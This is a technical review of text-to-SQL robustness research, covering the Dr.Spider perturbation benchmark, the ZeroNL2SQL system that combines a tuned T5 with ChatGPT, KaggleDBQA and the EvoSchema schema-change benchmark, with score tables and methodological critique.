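Codex and PICARD have almost the same overall averages but different weaknesses. On all three database sets, Codex was less accurate than PICARD before the changes and more accurate after them. On content equivalence, Codex still answered 188 of the 301 questions it had originally got right, and it correctly answered nine that it had originally got wrong. PICARD was usually more robust to reworded questions, and Codex had the higher robust accuracy on only one of those nine sets, the one with reworded values.

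Chang and colleagues attribute this pattern to Codex's training data. Code on GitHub contains many databases with abbreviated column names, so Codex would have seen names like `rank_pts`. Comments in code rarely resemble spoken questions, which might explain why Codex had trouble when a question asked "which teachers" without mentioning the column of names. They call this analysis subjective because OpenAI had not published full details of the training.

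The sample rows in the prompt are another plausible explanation, since they would have shown the new format. A model is unlikely to write 'D' when the rows show ones and zeros under `is_dog`, and a column called `nation` is easier to recognize with "France" and "Germany" below it. The rows would also explain Codex's better result on reworded values. However, the paper reports no run of Codex without them, so their effect can't be separated from that of the training data. Unlike PICARD, Codex was also not fine-tuned on Spider, so it had less opportunity to learn to copy column names from the question.

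Codex lost 27 points on content equivalence even when given three rows of data. The rows can show how a column stores its values, but the model still has to infer that the youngest person has the latest year of birth.

### Later models on the same test sets

More recent systems have improved a great deal on renamed columns and reworded values, but less on content equivalence. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CodeS, a family of open SQL models from 2023, that were fine-tuned on Spider. CodeS searches the database for values similar to words in the question. The table shows accuracy only on the perturbed items, because the paper gives no scores for the original versions.

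| Test set | CodeS 1B | CodeS 3B | CodeS 7B | CodeS 15B | CodeS 15B with DIVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns renamed with synonyms | 58.5 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Columns renamed with abbreviations | 68.6 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| Content equivalence | 53.9 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Reworded values | 59.7 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| Average of all 17 sets | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 76.5 |

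The 15-billion-parameter CodeS scored 19 points more than PICARD on reworded values but only four points more on content equivalence. It also did worse than the smallest CodeS model on content equivalence. Similarly, a larger T5 model brought almost no improvement in robust accuracy on that set. ZeroNL2SQL, which combines a small tuned model with ChatGPT, reached 56.8%.

DIVER uses GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to investigate the database before CodeS writes the query. GPT-4o splits the question into parts and investigates each with a set of tools. One tool lists up to 20 distinct values of a column, and another finds the stored values most similar to a phrase. After at most five rounds, GPT-4o writes a note about what it found, and CodeS receives the note with the question. A search for values with a similar meaning may not connect "state special school" with the stored code "SSS",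 but GPT-4o can make the connection from a list of the column's values.

With these notes, CodeS 15B gained ten points on content equivalence. Part of that gain could come from GPT-4o's reasoning about the question, but an experiment on BIRD, a dataset with much larger databases, suggests that the database lookups matter more. On a sample of about 150 questions, CodeS 3B scored 32.5% when the helper model could reason but not query the database, and 48.7% when it could do both. The notes also lowered CodeS 15B's accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points on six of Dr.Spider's nine question sets.

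In *VCoT-SQL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) report scores before and after each type of change for three models with about seven billion parameters. They trained the models to reason through a query clause by clause, and a second model then checked the result. The input included two example values for each column and any stored values that matched the question. Their best model's average score fell from 87.1% to 78.3% after the changes. Its score fell from 87.0% to 73.5% on the database sets, from 87.3% to 76.6% on the question sets and from 86.6% to 84.2% on the query sets.

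The 13.5-point drop on changed databases is smaller than PICARD's 23.9, but it is still the largest of the three drops. The paper doesn't report content equivalence separately, so the average could hide a much bigger drop there. Better training can reduce the losses further. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports gains on most Dr.Spider sets after training models that write out their reasoning to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones.

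None of these papers gives Dr.Spider scores for a leading general model of 2025 or 2026 writing the SQL on its own. The closest substitutes are the results Zhang and colleagues list for older tests. GPT-4o scored 81.9% on Spider's development set and 74.2% on Spider-Syn, so synonyms still caused difficulty for a large prompted model from 2024. It scored 82.9% on Spider-Realistic, but that set uses only some of the development questions, so the comparison with 81.9% is loose. The researchers also had GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, check queries written by one of their smaller models. This raised the Spider-Syn score from 77.6% to 79.3%, against 86.3% on the original development set. GPT-5.4 might score higher if it wrote the queries itself.

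### Synthetic changes to one public dataset

People devised the lists and rules behind all of the changes in Dr.Spider. *SQLSpace* (2025) criticizes robustness benchmarks in general because they can reveal only the weaknesses their designers thought of. A real database may also change in several ways at once. Dr.Spider never moves a column to another table, while *EvoSchema* (2026) includes split and merged tables. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) compares alternative designs for the same data and concludes that current systems based on language models are still not robust to these differences.

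The number of pairs also makes the results look more precise than they are. Spider's development set has 1,034 questions on 20 databases, so the 2,853 pairs with abbreviated columns must repeat many questions. With 382 independent pairs, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about five points either way, and repeated questions make the true margin wider. PICARD's loss of 45 points far exceeds that margin, but Codex's eight-point lead over PICARD after the change is less certain. The content-equivalence score also combines several kinds of conversion without reporting them separately, so it can't show whether models do worse on a year of birth than on a yes/no column.

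Some rewordings may also be faulty. On the items that all three annotators checked, their agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One of the paper's examples changes "Find all airlines" to "Show the number of airlines", which calls for a different answer. That example comes from the workers' versions and may not be in the final test set, but it shows that reviewers can miss a change of meaning.

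Dr.Spider measures execution accuracy on a single database, so some wrong queries are counted as correct because they happen to return the right result. *SynSQL* (2026) checked predictions on additional generated data. Scores on BIRD fell by 6 to 9% relative to the official ones, and two systems swapped ranks on Spider. Systems with close scores on Dr.Spider could also swap ranks if they were checked this way.

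Recent models may also have been trained on Spider's questions, which have been public since 2018. *SPENCE* (2026) found that models lost more than 10 points on Spider when a question's sentence structure differed greatly from the original, and treats this as a sign that they may have seen the questions in training. If so, their scores on the original items are too high, and part of their drop on the changed items comes from no longer being able to rely on memorized answers rather than from difficulty with the new database. The changed items have been public since Dr.Spider's release, so newer models may have been trained on those too, which would make them look more robust than they are.

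## ZeroNL2SQL, a small tuned model combined with a fixed large one

On Dr.Spider, Codex handled changed databases better than the fine-tuned PICARD, which did better on most reworded questions. Gu and colleagues built ZeroNL2SQL to combine these strengths. A small model tuned on Spider drafts the query's outline, and ChatGPT, whose weights stay fixed, completes it. The same researchers later published a journal version with more experiments, *Combining Small Language Models and Large Language Models for Zero-Shot NL2SQL* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), and the figures below come from it where the two versions differ. "Zero-shot" in both titles means that the system has no labelled examples from the test environment.

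The researchers divided the work this way after comparing the errors of the two kinds of model. Wrong tables or columns made up 42% of the large models' errors, often because the models returned more columns than the question required. Small tuned models were better at choosing what to return but had more trouble working out conditions from unfamiliar wording.

### A draft by T5 and a finished query by ChatGPT

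The paper's running example is a database with two tables. One, `course`, lists courses and their teachers. The other, `student`, contains this row:

| id | given_name | last_name | score | course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | timmy | ward | 92 | math |

The question is "Which course has the highest score for the student named timmothy ward?" A tuned model might look for the whole name in `given_name`, because that column's name resembles the word "named". ChatGPT might split the name correctly but also return the score and join the `course` table, which the query doesn't need. Both would search for "timmothy", although the database stores the name as "timmy".

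ZeroNL2SQL starts with T5-3B, which Gu and colleagues tuned on Spider's 7,000 training questions. The model doesn't write a whole query. It performs three separate tasks: choosing what to return, choosing the tables, and listing the SQL keywords that the query will need. Together they give an outline with gaps:

```sql
SELECT course FROM student
WHERE ... ORDER BY ... LIMIT ...
```

A model tuned on Spider may copy column names from the question. In one test, the question asked for the "highest attendance", and an ordinary tuned T5-3B wrote `max(attendance)`, but the table had no `attendance` column and stored the figure in a column called `highest`.

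To prevent this copying, ZeroNL2SQL numbers the tables and columns in T5's input, for example `t0: stadium (c0: stadium_id, c1: capacity, c2: highest, ...)`. T5 has to answer with labels such as `t0.c2`, which a program translates back into names. T5 can still choose the wrong column, but it can't invent one by repeating a word from the question.

T5 proposes four versions of the `SELECT` part, two sets of tables and two sets of keywords. A second small model, DeBERTa, scores each of the eight combinations of `SELECT` part and keywords against the question. For a question about the car models with the most horsepower, it scored returning only the car model higher than returning both the model and the make. ZeroNL2SQL then pairs the highest-scoring combination with each set of tables, which leaves at most two drafts. It doesn't rank the tables in this way because the right tables depend on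 how the database links them, which can't be determined from the wording of a question.

ChatGPT receives the question, the schema and the first draft, and writes a complete query. If the database software reports an error, ChatGPT receives the error message and can correct the query once. If the corrected query also fails, the system moves on to the second draft.

### Checking text values against the database

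Once a query runs, ZeroNL2SQL checks each condition that compares a column with a piece of text. It looks for the most similar stored value in the column that ChatGPT chose. If none is similar enough, it searches the rest of the table and then the whole database. ChatGPT receives the best match and its column, then rewrites the query. The system doesn't check numbers or conditions such as "greater than".

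PICARD's version of T5 looked for stored values that matched the question before writing the query. ZeroNL2SQL starts its search from a value and column that ChatGPT has already chosen, so it can correct a wrong column as well as a wrong spelling. This search might fix an error reported in *A comprehensive evaluation of ChatGPT's zero-shot Text-to-SQL capability* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). When asked how many models the American Motor Company had produced, ChatGPT looked for the company's name in `Maker`, a column of id numbers. A search of the whole database would find the name in another table, and ChatGPT could then add the missing join.

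The paper describes two ways to measure similarity. The first counts the letters that have to be inserted or deleted to turn one value into the other, divides by the length of the shorter value, and subtracts the result from 1. Turning "timmothy" into "timmy" means deleting three letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, well below the system's threshold of 0.65. The journal version spells the name "timothy", which requires four changes and scores 0.2.

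The printed formula may contain a mistake. The researchers recommend this method for abbreviations such as "HI" for "Hawaii", but the formula gives that pair −1, even if capitalization is ignored. Fuzzy-matching software commonly divides by the combined length of the two values instead. That would give 0.77 for "timmothy" and "timmy", enough to pass the threshold, and 0.5 for "HI" and "Hawaii".

The final system uses the second method, which compares sentence embeddings. These are lists of numbers computed by a language model, here Sentence-BERT, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Neither version of the paper gives the embedding score for "timmothy" and "timmy". The pair might not need to pass the threshold, because the algorithm as printed sends ChatGPT the best match from its last search regardless of the score. How the match is used then depends on ChatGPT.

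With the name corrected, the query should be:

```sql
SELECT course FROM student
WHERE given_name = 'timmy' AND last_name = 'ward'
ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1;
```

Both versions of the paper leave out `DESC`. Without it, the query sorts from the lowest score upwards and returns the student's worst course.

### Rejecting queries that return nothing

ZeroNL2SQL also rejects a query that runs but returns nothing, and tries again with the second draft. The researchers reason that a person would question an empty result. Such a result often comes from a misspelled value or a wrong column, but sometimes it is the correct answer. For example, no student in the first section's table comes from Spain, so the correct answer to "Which students come from Spain?" is an empty list.

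The system doesn't always lose a point on a correct query of this kind. If the second draft leads to a query that also returns nothing, the algorithm outputs that query, and execution accuracy counts it as correct because the gold query's result is empty too. The answer is wrong if the second query returns rows. Neither version of the paper reports how often this happened or how many gold queries return nothing. No experiment measures the effect of this check on its own.

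The check for empty results also misses many errors. For example, a query that counts students from "France" in a column that stores "FR" passes the check because it returns 0 rather than an empty result. The search for similar values might still correct the query.

### Scores on Dr.Spider

Fan and colleagues compared ZeroNL2SQL with ChatGPT alone and with RESDSQL, the strongest fine-tuned system in their comparison. RESDSQL ranks the tables and columns by relevance to the question, keeps the highest-ranked ones in the model's input, and writes an outline of the SQL before the full query. When used alone, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo from June 2023) received the question, the schema and a one-line instruction. All the figures are execution accuracy, and every row except the first covers changed items.

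| Test set | RESDSQL | ChatGPT | ZeroNL2SQL with ChatGPT | ZeroNL2SQL with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider's development set, unchanged | 84.1 | 72.4 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Columns renamed with synonyms | 68.3 | 58.7 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| Columns renamed with abbreviations | 70.0 | 64.7 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| Content equivalence | 40.1 | 54.5 | 56.8 | 72.0 |
| Reworded values | 53.2 | 54.9 | 70.6 | 68.9 |
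| Reversed sort order | 85.4 | 52.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| Average of all 17 changed sets | 71.7 | 63.5 | 74.9 | 77.2 |

ZeroNL2SQL with ChatGPT did better than both ChatGPT alone and RESDSQL on 11 of the 17 sets, and RESDSQL did better on the other six. More than half of ZeroNL2SQL's lead over RESDSQL comes from two sets, reworded values and content equivalence.

On questions that reword a stored value, ZeroNL2SQL scored about 16 points higher than ChatGPT and 17 higher than RESDSQL. Searching for similar stored values should help most here, because the question no longer uses the database's own word.

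On content equivalence, by contrast, ChatGPT alone answered 208 of the 382 questions correctly and the combination answered 217, so most of the advantage over RESDSQL came from ChatGPT. Searching for stored values added little here, as it did with T5-3B.

ChatGPT scored 54.5% on this set when given only the schema, while Codex scored 51.6% with sample rows in its prompt. A general model evidently didn't need sample rows to reach that level, though they may still have helped Codex, since it is a different model.

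With GPT-4 in place of ChatGPT, ZeroNL2SQL reached 72.0% on content equivalence, above the 57.6% that the CodeS model scored in 2026 with notes from GPT-4o. Fan and colleagues don't report GPT-4 alone on Dr.Spider, so we don't know how much T5's draft contributed. The draft added only nine correct answers for ChatGPT, which suggests that GPT-4 accounts for most of the improvement.

### Was ChatGPT really more stable?

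Gu and colleagues describe ChatGPT as "relatively stable" across the test sets. They point out that its 54.5% on content equivalence is close to its average of 63.5%, whereas SmBoP, a fine-tuned model, scored 37.2% there and 60.8% on average. But the average covers other questions, some easier and some harder, so it can't replace a score on the same items before the change. The 2023 version has no scores on unchanged items, so robustness can't be calculated from it.

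The journal version adds the first row of the table above, which allows a rough comparison. From the development set to the 17 changed sets, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 12% in relative terms, RESDSQL's by 15% and the combination's by 9%. The three-point difference between ChatGPT and RESDSQL is small, and the items in the development set don't match those in the changed sets. Judging by PICARD's scores, the original questions behind the content-equivalence set were unusually easy, so ChatGPT's real loss there may be larger than the 18-point drop from 72.4% to 54.5%.

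Liu and colleagues provide better evidence. In a March 2023 study, they tested ChatGPT on 12 datasets with a prompt from OpenAI's website and compared it with published fine-tuned systems, including the same version of RESDSQL.

| Test set | ChatGPT | RESDSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Spider's development set | 70.1 | 84.1 |
| Synonyms in the questions (Spider-Syn) | 58.6 | 76.9 |
| Column names replaced (ADVETA) | 58.5 | 54.4 |
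| Extra columns added (ADVETA) | 68.1 | 71.9 |

When the questions used synonyms, ChatGPT lost 11.5 points and RESDSQL lost 7.2. When the database's column names changed, ChatGPT lost 11.6 points and RESDSQL lost 29.7. With extra columns, ChatGPT lost 2 points and RESDSQL lost 12. ChatGPT was therefore more robust than RESDSQL to schema changes but less robust to reworded questions, much like Codex compared with PICARD.

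Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is very robust in general, partly because it trailed the best fine-tuned system by less on several changed test sets than on Spider. But the gap also shrinks when the fine-tuned system gets worse, even if ChatGPT does no better. The gap widened from 14 points on Spider to more than 18 on Spider-Syn and on Spider-Realistic, where the questions don't mention column names.

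When columns were renamed, ChatGPT beat RESDSQL on ADVETA (58.5% to 54.4%) but lost to it on Dr.Spider's synonyms (58.7% to 68.3%). ADVETA replaces more of the column names than Dr.Spider does, so RESDSQL seems to have depended much more than ChatGPT did on how many familiar names were left.

ChatGPT's low starting score was partly due to the simple prompts. *C3* (2023) describes a more elaborate way to prompt ChatGPT without labelled examples. This method scored 81.8% on Spider's development set, according to a comparison in *CodeS* (2024), against 82.0% for ZeroNL2SQL. On unchanged questions, better prompting therefore helped about as much as adding a tuned T5. That may not hold for Dr.Spider or for databases unlike Spider's.

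### KaggleDBQA, where everything changes at once

Dr.Spider usually changes one thing at a time, while *KaggleDBQA* (Lee, Polozov and Richardson, 2021) is a test set with new databases, questions and queries. It uses eight databases chosen at random from Kaggle, a website where people share data for analysis and competitions. They cover subjects such as wildfires, pesticide tests, nuclear power plants and school funding. The largest table in the *Pesticide* database has 2,333,911 rows, according to *From Questions to Queries* (2025).

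The column names are often cryptic. In the school database, `t_fed_rev` means total federal revenue, and `c14` and `c25` are categories of funding. Some values are also codes. In the pesticide database, an `origin` of 2 marks an imported sample, so answering "How many samples come from other countries?" requires that code, even though the table also has a `country` column.

Twenty people, who didn't have to know SQL, wrote 400 questions. They saw column descriptions instead of column names, and ten sample rows per table. SQL experts then wrote the queries. Removing about a third of the questions, such as yes/no questions and those SQL couldn't express, left 272. Only 8.7% mention every column the query uses in a condition, compared with 39.2% in Spider's development set. Lee and colleagues reserve 30% of the questions for adapting a system to each database and use the other 185 for testing.

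These are the scores for ZeroNL2SQL and its two rivals, with numbers of correct answers worked out from the percentages:

| System | Execution accuracy | Correct answers out of 185 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.3% | 45 |
| RESDSQL | 31.9% | 59 |
| ZeroNL2SQL with ChatGPT | 44.9% | 83 |

The combination's lead of 24 questions over RESDSQL is substantial, though the set is small. The 14-question gap between RESDSQL and ChatGPT is less certain. Gu and colleagues note that this gap is narrower than usual and argue that differences between training and test data don't affect ChatGPT. ChatGPT's scores are evidence against this, since they fell from 72.4% on Spider to 24.3% on KaggleDBQA, a relative loss of 66%, compared with 62% for RESDSQL. KaggleDBQA is harder for every system, so these losses don't measure the effect of unfamiliar data alone, but they give no sign that ChatGPT was unaffected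 by it.

On KaggleDBQA, GPT-4 alone scored 25.2%, little better than ChatGPT. With T5's drafts it scored 42.4%, slightly less than ChatGPT with the same help. A stronger general model therefore helped greatly on content equivalence but hardly at all on KaggleDBQA. The drafts also helped GPT-4 on GeoQuery, another database outside Spider, raising its score from 65.4% to 84.6%.

Lee and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from the column names. They replaced the cryptic names with readable ones, such as "total federal revenue" for `t_fed_rev`, and tested RAT-SQL after tuning it on a few questions from each database. Its score on a strict measure that compares queries clause by clause rose from 18.0% to 23.1%, so readable names alone solved only a small part of the problem. Adding the databases' column descriptions and adapting the model to the other Kaggle databases raised the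 original 18.0% to 26.8%. In a sample of errors, RAT-SQL often left out a condition that the question only implied, for example that plants "in preparation" have the status "Under Construction".

The dataset includes the descriptions, but the ChatGPT baseline received only the schema, and the account of ZeroNL2SQL doesn't mention them either. Anyone deploying such a system would normally have this documentation and could include it in the prompt, so the scores may understate what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do with these databases. Some other papers test on a different set of questions, so their scores may not be directly comparable. *From Questions to Queries*, for example, uses all 272 questions.

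### Which parts made the difference

Fan and colleagues swapped the models in the two steps. The table shows the results for KaggleDBQA and two Dr.Spider sets, one where a value implies the column and one where the query contains a different stored text.

| Draft written by | Query completed by | KaggleDBQA | Value implies the column | Different stored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | ChatGPT | 44.9 | 76.0 | 80.7 |
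| Tuned model | Tuned model | 29.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 25.6 | 67.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatGPT | Tuned model | 21.4 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| No draft | ChatGPT | 24.3 | 64.5 | 72.3 |

On KaggleDBQA, ZeroNL2SQL's gains depended on the tuned model's draft. When ChatGPT wrote the draft itself, it scored only about one point more than ChatGPT alone, even though it still had the search for stored values and the correction step. When the tuned model, rather than ChatGPT, completed the drafts, the score fell by 15 points. Part of that drop may come from losing the correction step, which was also removed because the small model couldn't respond to feedback.

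Numbering the columns was the most useful part of drafting. On KaggleDBQA, it raised the share of T5's `SELECT` parts that matched the reference from 55.1% to 61.1%, and the share for tables from 76.8% to 81.6%. Ranking the drafts with DeBERTa raised the `SELECT` figure by 2.8 points and the keyword figure by half a point. Nearly four in ten `SELECT` parts still didn't match, though the string comparison counts some acceptable variants as wrong.

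The researchers also compared several ways of finding stored values:

| Method | Value implies the column | Different stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Match words from the question, as earlier systems did | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Search only the chosen column | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Search the whole database at once | 62.8 | 64.7 |
| Search column, then table, then database | 76.0 | 80.9 |

Searching the whole database at once did worse than ChatGPT without any help. A match from an unrelated table can lead ChatGPT to change a correct condition. Widening the search step by step helped when the question didn't name the column, because ChatGPT was then more likely to have chosen the wrong one. Otherwise, searching the chosen column was enough. Sentence embeddings beat the letter-based method by 2.6 points, or about eight questions, on the first set and made no real difference on the second.

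Fan and colleagues also examined 300 errors in which ChatGPT had used the wrong value. In 268 of them, its value meant the same as the right one but was written differently, such as "T" for "True". In the other 32, it used a different value, such as "Alan" for "Alice", which a search by similarity can't be expected to correct.

The tuned model needs fewer training examples when it writes only drafts. In the 2023 version, Gu and colleagues reduced the training set from 7,000 questions to 2,000 and tested ZeroNL2SQL and RESDSQL on four test sets. ZeroNL2SQL lost 0.9 to 3.3 points, and RESDSQL lost 3.8 to 9.3.

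### Whether the threshold was tuned on the test sets

The researchers chose the similarity threshold of 0.65 through a search "in our evaluation", but they don't say which data they used. Their code repository, ruc-datalab's *ZeroNL2SQL*, lists Spider for training and only KaggleDBQA and Dr.Spider for testing. They could have set the threshold on Spider's development set, but even that would not have been fully independent of the test data, because Dr.Spider derives from the same questions. The comparison of search methods did use test data, since both of its sets are part of Dr.Spider.

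If the researchers used these results to choose the threshold and the search method, the scores on sets that depend on stored values are probably somewhat too high. This could matter for the overall lead over RESDSQL on Dr.Spider, which is only 3.2 points. It is unlikely to explain the 13-point lead on KaggleDBQA, where swapping the models showed that most of the gain depended on T5's drafts.

### Tuned and general models in later systems

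Within a year, a single fine-tuned model had caught up with the combination on Dr.Spider. CodeS with 15 billion parameters averages 75.1%, compared with 74.9% for ZeroNL2SQL with ChatGPT, and it needs no outside model. CodeS is nine points behind on the content equivalence set, however. *CodeS* attributes this to ZeroNL2SQL's use of embeddings to find stored values, whereas CodeS matches words, which takes less compute. But ChatGPT without any search already scored 54.5% on that set, so most of the nine points must have another cause.

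Fan and colleagues argued against fine-tuning a large model directly. Their tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 61.6% on Dr.Spider, and they suspected it had adapted too closely to the training data. However, the version of the same model tuned for *CodeS* scored 81.6% on Spider's development set, seven points more than theirs scored on that set. Their weak result may therefore be due to how they trained or prompted the model.

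Other researchers have also divided the task but assigned the steps differently. DTS-SQL (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2024) splits it into steps for small models and reached 60.3% on BIRD's test set, the best result at the time for a method with seven-billion-parameter models. DIVER (2026) reverses ZeroNL2SQL's order by having GPT-4o investigate the database before the tuned CodeS model writes the query. In VCoT-SQL (2026), a small tuned model writes the query and a second model checks it. These two recent systems still combine a small tuned model with a large general one, but the tuned model writes the whole query instead of an outline.

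## Split, merged and added tables in EvoSchema

Dr.Spider renames columns and changes value formats but leaves every column in its original table. People who run working databases also move columns between tables, and *Exploring Database Normalization Effects on SQL Generation* (Kohita, 2025) explains why. Suppose a university has one table of courses, and every mathematics course repeats that the department belongs to the Science division. If the division changes its name, someone has to update every one of those rows, and missing one leaves the data inconsistent. With a separate table of departments, one update is enough. Designers call this kind of splitting normalization. They also merge tables, because a query on one table is simpler and often faster than one that joins three.

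Databases change as organizations change. *EvoSchema* gives the example of a company that recorded one contact number per employee and now needs a work number and a personal one. The benchmark measures how well models handle such changes.

### Ten kinds of change with the question held fixed

EvoSchema starts from BIRD, whose databases average about 73 columns, compared with 22 in Spider. It keeps each question, changes the schema, and adapts the gold SQL where necessary. Theashema changes add, remove, rename, split and merge both columns and tables.

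One question in EvoSchema asks for the ID, sex and diagnosis of patients whose albumin, a blood protein, is below 3.5. The `ALB` column stores albumin values.

| Tables | Correct SQL |
|---|---|
| Original: `patient` and `laboratory` | `SELECT DISTINCT patient.ID, patient.SEX, patient.Diagnosis FROM patient JOIN laboratory ON patient.ID = laboratory.ID WHERE laboratory.ALB < 3.5` |
| Split: `laboratory` becomes `LabTest1`, `LabTest2` and `LabTest3` | `SELECT DISTINCT patient.ID, patient.SEX, patient.Diagnosis FROM patient JOIN LabTest1 ON patient.ID = LabTest1.ID WHERE LabTest1.ALB < 3.5` |
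| Merged: both become `patient_laboratory` | `SELECT DISTINCT ID, SEX, Diagnosis FROM patient_laboratory WHERE ALB < 3.5` |

The split means the model has to find which of three similar tables contains albumin, while merging removes the need for a join. The merged table in this example is not very realistic. Its primary key, the column that identifies each row, is the patient's ID, so each patient can have only one row of results.

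Language models produced most of the changes. GPT-3.5 invented new names and extra columns, while GPT-4 decided how to split or merge tables and rewrote the SQL. About 30% of the splits and merges were low quality. Five annotators with SQL experience therefore spent about 175 hours checking and correcting the test items, but nobody checked the training items.

The researchers split and merged columns by hand in the test set, and only for names, dates and addresses. This produced 37 items with split columns and 44 with merged ones, compared with more than 1,100 for every other kind of change.

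EvoSchema tests six models, all from 2024 or earlier. It prompts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any tuning, and it fine-tunes two versions of each of four open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Code Llama, Mistral, Llama 3 and SQLCoder). One version was trained on BIRD's 9,426 original training questions. The other was also trained on the same questions with changed schemas, about 73,000 items in all.

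The models received the question and a set of `CREATE TABLE` statements. For unchanged items, these statements covered only the tables relevant to the question. To "add tables", the researchers included the statements for one to three other tables from the same database.

### Why Code Llama joined tables it did not need

The paper's main measure for these changes is the table-match F1 score, which compares the tables in the predicted query with those in the gold SQL. Precision is the share of predicted tables that are correct, and recall is the share of correct tables that the model included. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

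Suppose the schema for the albumin question also includes `appointment` and `doctor`, and the model joins all four tables. Its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/2, so its F1 is 0.67. The query can also return the wrong patients, because an ordinary join with `appointment` drops patients without one.

These are the table-match scores, multiplied by 100:

| Change | Code Llama, original schemas in training | Code Llama, varied schemas in training | GPT-4 |
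|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| Tables added | 57.9 | 89.5 | 85.8 |
| Tables split | 72.0 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| Tables merged | 85.3 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Tables renamed | 88.8 | 90.3 | 88.5 |
| Columns renamed | 85.3 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| Columns split | 83.8 | 89.2 | 86.3 |

Adding tables lowered Code Llama's score by 32 points, to 57.9, and GPT-4's by three. A model that joined every table would score 67 on the albumin question with two tables added, and 50 on a question that needs one table and has two added. Code Llama's score is between these, so it probably joined every table much of the time.

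The models may have learned to join every table instead of choosing among them, because the training inputs contained only relevant tables and joining them all was usually correct. The researchers tested this idea by training another copy of Code Llama on the original questions, changing only the schemas, to which they added irrelevant tables.

| Test items | Relevant tables only in training | Irrelevant tables added in training | All changes in training |
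|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.8 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| Tables added | 57.9 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| Tables split | 72.0 | 67.3 | 81.6 |
| Columns renamed | 85.3 | 81.9 | 85.1 |

Adding irrelevant tables to the training inputs recovered 30 of the 32 points, which is strong evidence that most of the drop came from how the researchers built those inputs. A developer who tunes a model on complete schemas may never see this drop. Code Llama still fell from 87.2 to 61.1 when the test questions used databases from the training set, so unfamiliar databases were not the main cause.

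For split tables, the same training lowered that score from 72.0 to 67.3. A table such as `doctor` is easy to rule out by its subject, but `LabTest1`, `LabTest2` and `LabTest3` all contain laboratory results, and only their columns show which one the query needs. That might be why training with unrelated tables didn't help. The experiment reports only how well tables and columns matched, so the training's effect on the final answers is unknown.

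### Execution accuracy and human judgments

A query can use the right tables and still be wrong, so the researchers also measured execution accuracy. They had to fill the restructured databases with invented values, and they discarded items whose gold SQL then failed to run. This left 824 of the 1,515 items with split tables and 569 of the 1,139 with merged tables. Different questions dropped out of each set, so the scores in different rows of the next table are only loosely comparable.

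People also judged a random sample of up to 200 items for each kind of change. All figures are percentages of correct queries, and "original" and "varied" refer to Code Llama's training.

| Change | Execution: original | Execution: varied | Execution: GPT-4 | Human: original | Human: varied | Human: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | 47 | 65 | 64 | 62 |
| Tables added | 40 | 58 | 48 | 46 | 62 | 56 |
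| Tables split | 38 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 60 | 57 |
| Tables merged | 43 | 45 | 45 | 54 | 58 | 55 |
| Tables renamed | 56 | 55 | 47 | 64 | 61 | 58 |
| Columns renamed | 54 | 52 | 45 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Columns split | 41 | 62 | 46 | 41 | 62 | 46 |

Training on varied schemas helped with added and split tables on both measures, but not with renamed columns. With 200 items, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The large percentage gain on split columns comes from only eight more correct answers, 23 out of 37 instead of 15.

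On unchanged items, human judges accepted 62% of GPT-4's queries, while the automatic measure passed 47%. The gap for Code Llama was only seven points. GPT-4 had not learned BIRD's conventions, so the automatic measure probably rejected many of its reasonable queries, as it did with Codex on Spider. GPT-4's lower execution scores are therefore a poor guide to how it compares with the tuned models. The evidence on its stability is clearer. Table changes barely affected its execution accuracy, though human judges rated it somewhat worse on split and merged tables.

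The researchers also gave GPT-4 three randomly chosen examples of questions with changed schemas. Its average in the human evaluation stayed at 58%. The examples clearly helped only with split columns, where correct answers rose from 17 to 22 out of 37. Names and dates split in a few predictable ways, so one example can apply to another question, whereas tables can be split in many more ways.

Another way to deal with irrelevant tables is to remove them before writing the query. In a version of CHESS, GPT-4o chose the relevant tables and columns, and the Code Llama trained on original schemas wrote the SQL. This combination scored 57% in human evaluation on added tables, compared with 46% for Code Llama alone and 62% after training on varied schemas. The selection step sometimes removed columns the query needed, particularly after merges.

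Training on varied schemas slightly lowered Llama 3's execution accuracy on unchanged items, from 55% to 51%, but SQLCoder's stayed at 58%. In one error, a model trained this way answered a question about payments in Czech crowns with a query that included an unrequested condition limiting transaction numbers to 1 through 1,000.

The version trained on varied schemas also saw nearly eight times as many items. The extra training alone is unlikely to explain its gains, since accuracy on unchanged schemas didn't improve. The kind of change in the training data mattered more. Code Llama trained on column changes but not table changes had a table-match score of 58.9 on added tables and 73.3 on split ones, about the same as without any varied training. The 89.5 therefore shows that a model can learn to handle a kind of change it was trained on, but gives little reason to expect the same with a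 new kind.

### Guessing the structure of a query from the question

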